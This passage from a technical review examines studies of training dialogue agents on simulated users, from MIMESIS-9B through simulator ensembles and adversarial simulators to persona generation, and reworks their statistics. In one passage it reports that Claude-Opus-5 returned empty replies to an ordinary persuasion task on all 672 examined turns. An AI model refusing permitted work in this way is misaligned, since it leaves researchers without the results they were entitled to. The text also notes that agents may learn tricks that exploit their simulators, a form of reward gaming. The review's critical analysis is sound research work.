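The nine gains are also not independent, because they all compare the same two agents on the same 1,010 tasks. If one training run happened to go well, that agent would probably do better with every user, and Phan and colleagues report no repeated runs. They did train another agent with MIMESIS-9B using a different learning method, InfoPO. It averaged 26.65, only 0.55 above the agent trained with GPT-5.5, and did worse than that agent with three of the nine users. Changing the learning method therefore removed nearly all of the average gain from changing the simulator.

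The training was also short, and 51,200 conversations may be too few to reveal a late decline like the one in LOGIGEN. The 8-billion-parameter agent in *UserRL* reached 56.5 on the same scale, although it was first trained to imitate successful dialogues and was tested with GPT-4o as the user. It is not known whether MIMESIS-9B's advantage would persist in an agent that good.

### Two environments supply most of the gain

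The paper describes the average as a mean across environments, but the numbers only add up if each environment counts in proportion to its test tasks. Travel booking then makes up 47% of the average. The next table splits the gain by environment, averaging the scores over the nine users (for persuasion, over the eight that took part):

| Environment | Test tasks | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS-9B | Points of the average gain |
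|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 471 | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 0.25 |
| τ-bench | 165 | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 0.23 |
| Web search (held out) | 125 | 32.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 0.40 |
| Number rule | 78 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 1.10 |
| Story puzzle | 48 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 0.00 |
| Persuasion | 42 | 44.0 | 34.6 | 43.7 | 0.33 |
| Guessing game (held out) | 41 | 39.0 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 0.02 |
| Missing details (held out) | 40 | 174.6 | 164.9 | 192.9 | 1.11 |

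The number-rule and missing-details tasks make up 12% of all tasks but account for nearly two thirds of the gain. The missing-details task contributes so much partly because its score isn't capped at 100, since an agent can earn up to a full point for each important detail it asks about. On τ-bench, which was first used to make the case for the new simulator, the gain is 1.4 points, and there is no gain with four of the nine simulated users.

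The number-rule result is hard to credit to a better simulated user. In *UserRL*'s version of the task, a small program applies the rule, and no language model plays the user in training or testing. If Phan and colleagues kept that design, MIMESIS-9B could only have helped indirectly, through what the agent learned in the other environments. The InfoPO agent also trained with MIMESIS-9B and scored only 7.7 on this task. Without this task, the average gain falls to 2.5 points but stays positive with all nine users.

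In the same task, the agent trained with MIMESIS-9B solved between 15.4% and 25.6% of the number puzzles, depending on which of the nine models was the test user. None of those models should have taken part, so the spread gives an idea of the noise.

Compared with its starting point, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 was worse at asking for missing details with seven of the nine users, and less persuasive with all eight that cooperated. Persuasion was one of its training tasks, so the drop in persuasion could be simulator overfitting, but confirming that would require the agent's persuasion score with GPT-5.5. Training with MIMESIS-9B left persuasion about the same as at the start, so the apparent gain there comes from avoiding a loss.

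### How independent the nine users are

Osim-8B and MIMESIS-9B are closely related. Zhou and colleagues trained Osim-8B on a corpus of 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources and on 23 simulation tasks. For MIMESIS-9B, Phan and colleagues took conversations from the same corpus and used all 23 tasks, then added the thoughts and the 13 behaviours. They also started from a newer Qwen model and trained one simulator on every task at once, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained a specialist for each task and merged the specialists.

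The links extend beyond Osim-8B. The 23 tasks include several from the developers of HumanLM-8B and one from the Sotopia project, and some of Osim's developers also built Ditto-8B. All four of these simulated users might therefore resemble what an agent trained with MIMESIS-9B has already seen in training.

The average gain is almost the same with the four related simulators (3.44) as with the five frontier models (3.43). If that familiarity explained the result, the gain should be larger with the related simulators. The gain with GPT-5.6 is one of the largest, at 4.25, although the other agent might have been expected to do better with it because GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 come from the same developer. So shared training data probably isn't the main reason for the higher scores.

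All nine simulated users are language models, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that simulators from different developers may share biases. Several also score the agent's performance. In the persuasion task, as *UserRL* set it up, one model both writes the user's reply and reports how far the user's opinion has moved. An agent that had learned which arguments persuade language models could do well with all nine.

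Claude-Opus-5 refused to do the persuasion task. It returned no text on any of the 672 turns that the researchers examined, while Claude-Sonnet-5 answered the same prompt normally. The environment replaced each empty reply with a stock sentence about not understanding the argument and awarded no points, so every agent scored zero. Without the logs, Claude-Opus-5 would look like a user whom no agent could persuade. The refusals don't explain why the gain was smallest with Claude-Opus-5, since leaving out persuasion only raises that gain from 1.46 to 1.52.

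### Realism, difficulty or variety

MIMESIS-9B differs from GPT-5.5 in at least three ways that could matter for training. It is closer to real users on several measures, it is probably harder for an agent to serve, and it shows a wider range of behaviour. The experiment changes all three together, so it can't separate their effects.

Difficulty alone is a doubtful explanation. GRPO learns nothing from eight attempts that all earn the same reward. If a task counts only as a success or a failure, an agent that succeeds 82% of the time will succeed in all eight attempts about 20% of the time. At 64%, that falls to 3%, so a strong agent would learn more from a harder user. But this agent was weak. It succeeded in about 15% of τ-bench tasks even after training, and at that level all eight attempts fail 27% of the time. A harder user that lowered its success to 10% would raise this to 43% and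 leave it with less to learn from. (Most of the other environments give partial credit, so the effect there would be smaller.)

The missing-details task offers some support for variety. An agent benefits from asking good questions only when the user holds back preferences, which would explain why the agent asked better questions after training with MIMESIS-9B and worse ones after training with GPT-5.5. However, the InfoPO agent scored 176.3 on this task, barely above the untrained model, so practice with a less forthcoming user was not enough by itself.

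Training agents with other simulated users could distinguish between the explanations. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B made τ-bench harder than people did without behaving like them, so training an agent with it would test the effect of difficulty without realism. Osim-8B matches human behaviour on τ-bench about as well as MIMESIS-9B (80.4 and 80.2 on a 100-point index) but never practised the 13 behaviours. Phan and colleagues built a version of MIMESIS-9B without those behaviours, which scored 73.9 on the index, but they report no agent trained with it. They also trained agents with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 to check the coaching method, but published only the rewards during training. Those agents' scores with the nine test users would have shown whether GPT-5.5 was an unusually poor choice of training user.

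None of these agents ever talked to a person, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. In the trial with 283 people, every simulator overrated one of the assistants, so agreement among nine simulators can't replace a human test. Repeating the small human test from *UserRL* would probably reveal little, because it used only the story puzzle and the guessing game, where the agents trained with GPT-5.5 and MIMESIS-9B scored almost the same. A trial in which people bring vague requests, or real complaints about an order, would better test whether a more realistic simulator trains a better agent.

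## Training one policy on several simulators

Phan and colleagues trained each of their agents on one simulator and compared the results. A developer who has several simulators can instead train a single policy on all of them, as a simulator ensemble. This may keep the policy from learning tricks that work on only one simulator, because they would fail too often on the others. An ensemble can also improve coverage, but only of situations that at least one of its members produces.

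### Average score or worst score

The simplest objective is the average score over $N$ simulators:

$$\max_p \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(p,u_i).$$

In practice, the training program picks a simulator at random for each dialogue. A more cautious developer might maximise the worst score instead:

$$\max_p \; \min_{i} \; J(p,u_i).$$

The two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose a booking agent could learn either a quick policy, which asks for several details at once, or a careful one, which asks for them one at a time and confirms each answer. Simulators A and B play callers in a hurry, and C plays a caller who can only deal with one question per turn. These success rates are invented:

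| Testing simulator | Quick policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Worst | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The quick policy has a higher average score but a lower worst score than the careful one. Weighting the simulators equally assumes that a third of real callers resemble C. If A and B split the remaining weight equally, the careful policy has the higher average only when C's share is above 62.5%.

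The worst score also has a problem familiar from the transfer drop, which is that it mixes in difficulty. C is the hardest caller for both policies, so the worst-case rule looks only at C. If C is hard because it is faulty, the rule will sacrifice success with two good simulators for a small gain with a bad one. A developer can correct for this by minimising the largest mismatch loss:

$$\min_p \; \max_i \; \big[J(p_i,u_i) - J(p,u_i)\big],$$

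where $p_i$ is the policy trained on simulator $i$ alone. Suppose those policies score 0.95 with A, 0.90 with B and 0.55 with C. The quick policy's largest loss is then 0.15, with C, and the careful policy's is 0.25, with A and B, so this rule chooses the quick policy. It requires an extra training run for every simulator, to find the reference scores.

A better agent might avoid the choice by first asking one question and using the reply to judge what kind of caller it has. Training on an ensemble gives the agent an incentive to learn this, but training on a single simulator with uniform habits does not.

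Adaptive methods change the mix of simulators during training, usually by running more dialogues with those on which the policy currently does worst. This moves the objective partway from average towards worst-case performance, so faulty simulators cause some of the same problems as in worst-case training.

### Five copies of one simulator

Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021), in *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, made an ensemble without designing any new simulators. They started from a rule-based simulator for MultiWOZ, which they call the expert simulator, and trained neural networks to imitate it. At each turn, a network receives the user's goal and everything the agent has done so far, and estimates the probability $m_{t,i}$ that the expert simulator would use dialogue act $i$ next. Training minimises

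$$L = -\frac{1}{|A|\,T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{|A|}\Big[a_{t,i}\log m_{t,i} + (1-a_{t,i})\log(1-m_{t,i})\Big],$$

where $a_{t,i}$ is 1 if the expert simulator did use that act and 0 if it did not, $|A|$ is the number of possible acts and $T$ is the number of turns. The networks have the same structure and differ only in the random weights they start from. Tang and colleagues call the set a Diversified User Model Ensemble.

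The copies make mistakes, which can build up over a dialogue in the same way as SFTuser's. Tang and colleagues have no filter that throws out bad dialogues. They limit how far a copy can lead the conversation:

1. The agent completes a whole dialogue with the expert simulator.
2. The program goes back to a random turn in it and lets one of the copies play the user from there, for at most five turns.
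3. The policy learns from the original dialogue and from this short branch.
4. The copies learn from the new expert dialogues too, so they keep up as the agent changes.

The best setting used five copies and one branch turn for every five turns with the expert simulator. Tang and colleagues tried this with three reinforcement-learning methods. They also tried letting the copies play the user for whole dialogues. The success rates were:

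| Learning method | Expert simulator only | Whole dialogues with copies | Short branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 77.9% | 69.0% | 84.5% |
| DQN | 74.4% | 72.1% | 85.2% |
| GDPL | 86.5% | 72.8% | 93.2% |

Short branches added 6.6 to 10.8 points, while unrestricted use of the copies subtracted 2.3 to 13.7. Success peaked with an ensemble of five copies and was lower with seven or nine. The GDPL agent became slightly worse at giving information, even though it booked the right places more often.

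All these tests used the expert simulator, which was also used in training, so the gains show that the branches helped the agent learn to serve that one simulated user. The branches probably gave the agent practice in situations it seldom reached with the expert simulator alone. Tang and colleagues did not test the policies with an unseen simulator or with people, so it is unknown whether the policies transferred any better.

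There is a reason to doubt that they would. Suppose 20% of real callers ask for another hotel after the first suggestion, and the expert simulator never does. Its copies might do so 0%, 1% or 2% of the time, by mistake. Write $f$ for the real rate, $g$ for the expert simulator's rate and $\varepsilon_i$ for the random error of copy $i$. The average error of $E$ copies is

$$(g - f) + \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\varepsilon_i.$$

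Adding copies shrinks the second term if their random errors are independent, but it doesn't change the first. The copies also share a gap in their input, which includes the agent's earlier acts but not the user's. As a result, none of them has a direct record of whether it has already asked for the postcode.

Tang and colleagues measured diversity by how much the copies' choices of acts differed, and found that the average difference grew with the size of the ensemble. This is odd, because if copies differ only in their random starting weights, the average difference between two of them should not depend on how many there are. Differences among the copies are also a poor guide to coverage, since copies can differ in many ways without behaving as a real caller would.

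### Training one simulator to be less predictable

A developer can also seek variety within a single simulator. In *Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation*, Keizer, Dockes and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated restaurant customer together with a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the simulator's replies from recorded human ones. The simulator is rewarded for any reply that the discriminator classifies as human, whereas ordinary training pushes it towards the reply that the recorded user gave.

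The best adversarial simulator matched the recorded replies less closely than an ordinary learned simulator did (an F-score of 34 against 49), but its choices were more varied. Keizer and colleagues report that it produced policies with an 8.3-point higher success rate. Nearly all of the gain came from one test user:

| Test user | Trained on the ordinary simulator | Trained on the best adversarial simulator |
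|---|---|---|
| Six learned simulators, average | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| Agenda-based simulator | 72.7% | 88.7% |
| People | 86.6% | 88.2% |

The headline figure averages a 0.7-point gain with the learned simulators and a 15.9-point gain with the agenda-based one. Keizer and colleagues suspect that the agenda-based simulator exaggerates the differences, because it can get stuck in a loop that a more varied user would escape. In tests with people, the gain was 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 3.3. People did feel better understood by the policies trained with the adversarial simulator, rating them 4.93 out of 6 for understanding, compared with 4.61.

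Adversarial training did not always produce a better policy. Two of the four adversarial simulators were first trained for 10 or 30 rounds to copy the recordings. They were less varied than the other two, and the policies trained on them did worse overall than those trained on the ordinary simulator.

### Four different restaurant customers

In *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, Liu and colleagues trained one policy on four really different simulated restaurant customers from those described earlier: AgenT, AgenR, SLT and the GPT simulator. They kept AgenG, SLR and SLE for testing. Their framework, MUST, covers four ways of combining simulators.

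When the policy was trained on one simulator after another, it forgot what it had learned earlier. After training on AgenT and then AgenR, it succeeded in 93.0% of dialogues with AgenR. Training on SLT next cut this to 59.5%, and training on GPT after that cut it to 47.5%. These last two stages only made the policy worse. Before them, it averaged 92.4% over the four simulators, slightly more than any policy trained on all four at once.

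Another method merges the simulators instead of alternating between them. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a single GPT-based simulator on dialogues from the rule-based simulators and real users, then used it to train a policy.

The remaining two methods draw a simulator for each dialogue, either uniformly or adaptively. The adaptive version treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which slot machine to play next. Each simulator is a machine, and the payoff is the improvement in the policy. After 40,000 dialogues with uniform mixing, the program tests the policy on each simulator every 2,000 dialogues and updates the probabilities:

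$$\hat{x}_j = x_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}}, \qquad z_j = \frac{1}{\hat{x}_j - \tau \min_k x_k}, \qquad p_j = \frac{z_j}{\sum_k z_k}.$$

Here $x_j$ is the latest success rate with simulator $j$, $T_j$ is the number of dialogues held with it, $t$ is the total number of dialogues, and $\tau = 0.75$ controls how strongly the rule favours hard simulators. The result $p_j$ is the probability of choosing simulator $j$ next.

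For example, suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time with AgenR, 80% with AgenT, 80% with GPT and 95% with SLT. After 10,000 dialogues with each, the square-root term is about 0.05. AgenR then has $z = 1/(0.65 - 0.45) = 5$, AgenT and GPT each have 2.5, and SLT has 1.8. On average, AgenR gets 42% of the next dialogues, AgenT and GPT get 21% each, and SLT gets 15%. In the real run, AgenR received 45.1%.

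In an ordinary bandit rule, the square-root term is a bonus that favors rarely tried machines, but MUST puts it in the denominator, so a simulator that the agent has rarely met becomes slightly less likely to be chosen. The term still evens out the probabilities a little, because it adds something to every denominator. Liu and colleagues found that the policy learned more slowly without it, but the version they tested also left out the term with $\tau$. In the example, that version gives probabilities of 32%, 24%, 24% and 20%. These are close to uniform, so the slower learning may come from losing the emphasis on hard simulators.

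These are the success rates over 200 dialogues per cell, with the best single-simulator policy for comparison:

| Testing simulator | AgenR only | Merged | Uniform mix | Adaptive mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenT (in the mix) | 96.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| AgenR (in the mix) | 90.0% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| SLT (in the mix) | 98.5% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| GPT (in the mix) | 80.5% | 80.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
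| AgenG (unseen) | 97.5% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| SLR (unseen) | 97.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| SLE (unseen) | 82.0% | 82.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Average of the three unseen | 92.3% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| People | 84% | 90% | 92% | 92% |

The adaptive policy is 2.3 points ahead of the AgenR policy on the unseen simulators, which is about 1.7 standard errors. The whole advantage comes from SLE. The policy trained on GPT alone scored 92.0% with SLE, so the adaptive policy probably learned to handle SLE from its training with GPT.

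In tests with people, both mixed policies succeeded in 46 of 50 dialogues and the AgenR policy in 42. The 8-point difference has a standard error of about 6.5, so it does not establish that mixing simulators is better than training on the best one. Mixing was clearly better than training on a poor one, since the policies trained only on SLT and only on GPT had succeeded in 34% and 58% of their dialogues, respectively. That may be reason enough for a developer to mix simulators when they don't know in advance which is best.

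Uniform and adaptive mixing did equally well in tests with people and were about one standard error apart on the unseen simulators. The adaptive rule's main advantage was that its policy reached a high success rate after fewer training dialogues with three, four or five simulators. But the rule needs 200 test dialogues with each simulator at every update. With four simulators and 60,000 adaptive training dialogues, that adds about 24,000 dialogues, which are not counted in the training steps. A full adaptive run took around 15 hours on one graphics processor. With eight simulators, the gain in speed was small. Four of the eight were GPT models fine-tuned on dialogues from the rule-based simulators, and Liu and colleagues suggest that such near-copies push the sampling probabilities towards uniform.

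### Leaving one simulator out

A policy's scores with the simulators in its own ensemble are training scores, like those on the diagonal of the train-test matrix. They can't show whether the policy has learned to serve users in general or has only overfit to the four simulators. To find out, a developer has to leave a simulator out of training and test the policy on it.

In leave-one-out testing, the developer does this for every simulator in turn. Write $p_{-i}$ for the policy trained on all the simulators except $i$. Its mismatch loss on the missing one is

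$$J(p_i,u_i) - J(p_{-i},u_i).$$

A full test of $N$ simulators takes $N$ ensemble runs, plus $N$ single-simulator runs for the reference scores.

Liu and colleagues did not run the full procedure, but one of their additional experiments is the most informative example of it. They trained on only AgenT, SLT and GPT, then tested with AgenR. The policy trained on AgenR scores 90.0% with that simulator. The uniform mix scored 55.0%, a mismatch loss of 35 points, and the adaptive mix scored 55.5%. Training on AgenT alone had already given 54.0%, so adding the other two simulators raised the score by about a point. The uniform mix scored 97.5%, 96.0% and 82.5% with the three simulators it was trained on, so testing with only those would not have revealed the failure.

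This mix also did worse than a single well-chosen simulator. On AgenG, SLR and SLE, which neither policy had trained on, the uniform three-simulator policy averaged 88.8% and the policy trained on AgenR alone averaged 92.3%. Liu and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that their method is insensitive to the choice of simulators. The four-simulator ensemble did well largely because it contained AgenR.

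This kind of test is stricter the more the missing simulator differs from the rest. AgenG chooses its acts by the same rules as AgenT and AgenR, and SLR shares its design with SLT, so the three unseen simulators in the main experiment all closely resembled simulators in the training mix. Leaving out one of Tang and colleagues' copies would test almost nothing. A stricter test leaves out a whole family, for example by training on the learned simulators and testing on the agenda-based ones. In the 2019 matrix, policies trained on a single learned simulator lost an average of 68 points when tested on agenda-based ones, and nothing suggests that training on a mix of three learned simulators would avoid the problem. Even this test can't expose a flaw that every available simulator has, such as the willingness to answer four questions at once in the 2005 experiment.

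### Personas and uncooperative users for language-model agents

For agents built on language models, the easiest ensemble to build is one model with several personas. Suh and colleagues drew personas uniformly at random during training, which is the simplest form of the average objective, and kept the persona fixed across attempts at the same task. Training with GRPO on other ensembles requires the same precaution, because personas can differ a lot in difficulty. In *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026), goal achievement varied by 15.8 points across eight personas. The paper recommends explicit personas over a high sampling temperature, because a high temperature makes one persona behave so differently from one conversation to the next that a tester can't tell what caused a result.

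Simply asking a language model for varied personas produces little variety. Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, measured this on τ²-bench retail tasks by describing each conversation with 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the user objects. They calculated the distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, and from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one, and converted the result to a coverage score between 0 and 1. Ten personas written in a single request scored 0.10, compared with 0.61 for small groups of real conversations.

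To do better, they had a language model repeatedly rewrite the program that generates the personas, a method called Persona Policies. These "policies" are instructions for the simulated user, not the agent's policy. The search favoured programs whose simulated customers had high coverage and could fool a classifier trained to recognise humans. The final program scored 0.60 for coverage. Its personas include a distracted commuter, a suspicious customer who guards their privacy and a forgetful older person. In one comparison, real customers wrote 9 words per message, the standard simulator 55 and the new personas 11.

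Chopra and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of the open model Gemma-4-31B on successful conversations. One learned only from conversations with the standard simulated customer, and the other from a mixture that included the personas. The amount of data and the number of training steps were the same. This was imitation, not reinforcement learning, so the agents had less opportunity to discover tricks of their own. The test included four deliberately difficult customers that neither agent had trained with:

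| Simulated customer | Retail: standard only | Retail: with personas | Airline: standard only | Airline: with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% | 75.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Skeptical | 15.0% | 17.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Incoherent | 22.5% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Impatient | 20.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Confused | 27.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Average of the four difficult | 21.3% | 25.0% | 33.8% | 41.3% |

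(The paper gives 40.0% as the airline average for the agent trained only on the standard customer, but the four scores behind it average 33.8%.)

The personas clearly helped only with the confused customer and, in the airline tasks, the impatient one. They made no difference with the incoherent customer in either domain. The retail test had 40 tasks and the airline test 20, so the average gain in each domain comes from six more successful conversations. The four customers were also partly familiar. The search for personas had started from terse, skeptical, frustrated and ambiguous users, and Chopra and colleagues note that second-guessing, the confused customer's main habit, was common among the finished personas.

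Chopra and colleagues also had 36 people hold 239 conversations with the two agents. Success rose from 29.5% to 36.4% with the agent trained with personas. They report this as a 23% improvement, which is relative. The absolute gain is 6.9 points, with a standard error of about 6 points if all the conversations are independent. A comparison within tasks was more favourable, with the odds of success about twice as high for the agent trained with personas. It also took fewer unwanted actions (10.2% compared with 18.6%), though its conversations were slightly longer. The participants' behaviour was partly scripted, because the chat window suggested what their character might want or feel next.

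Both agents did far worse with people than with the standard simulated customer, and succeeded with people about as often as with the difficult simulated customers. Some of the gap between people and the standard customer may be technical, since the system ended any chat in which a reply took more than 90 seconds. Still, training with personas closed only a small part of it.

Personas of one language model have the same weakness as Tang and colleagues' copies, though it is milder. Each persona changes how the customer talks but not the customer's goal or private facts. A suspicious customer may refuse to give an order number, but a customer can have lost the number only if the original task says so. The personas also share any habits that the underlying model keeps regardless of its instructions. Using several models to play the customer, as LOGIGEN recommends, would vary those habits too,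 though each LOGIGEN agent trained with only one. Chopra and colleagues ran their persona generator with three models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, but they did so to compare simulators, not to train one agent on a mixture. A leave-one-out test for such a mixture would have to exclude a whole model, with all its personas.

The search for personas also requires many conversations. Scoring each candidate program takes 25 to 50 complete conversations, and the search can try up to 70 candidates. It needs real conversations from the same domain as well, 222 for retail and 90 for airlines. Chopra and colleagues did not train an agent on the ten personas that a single request produces, so the experiment does not show how much of the agent's improvement required the search.
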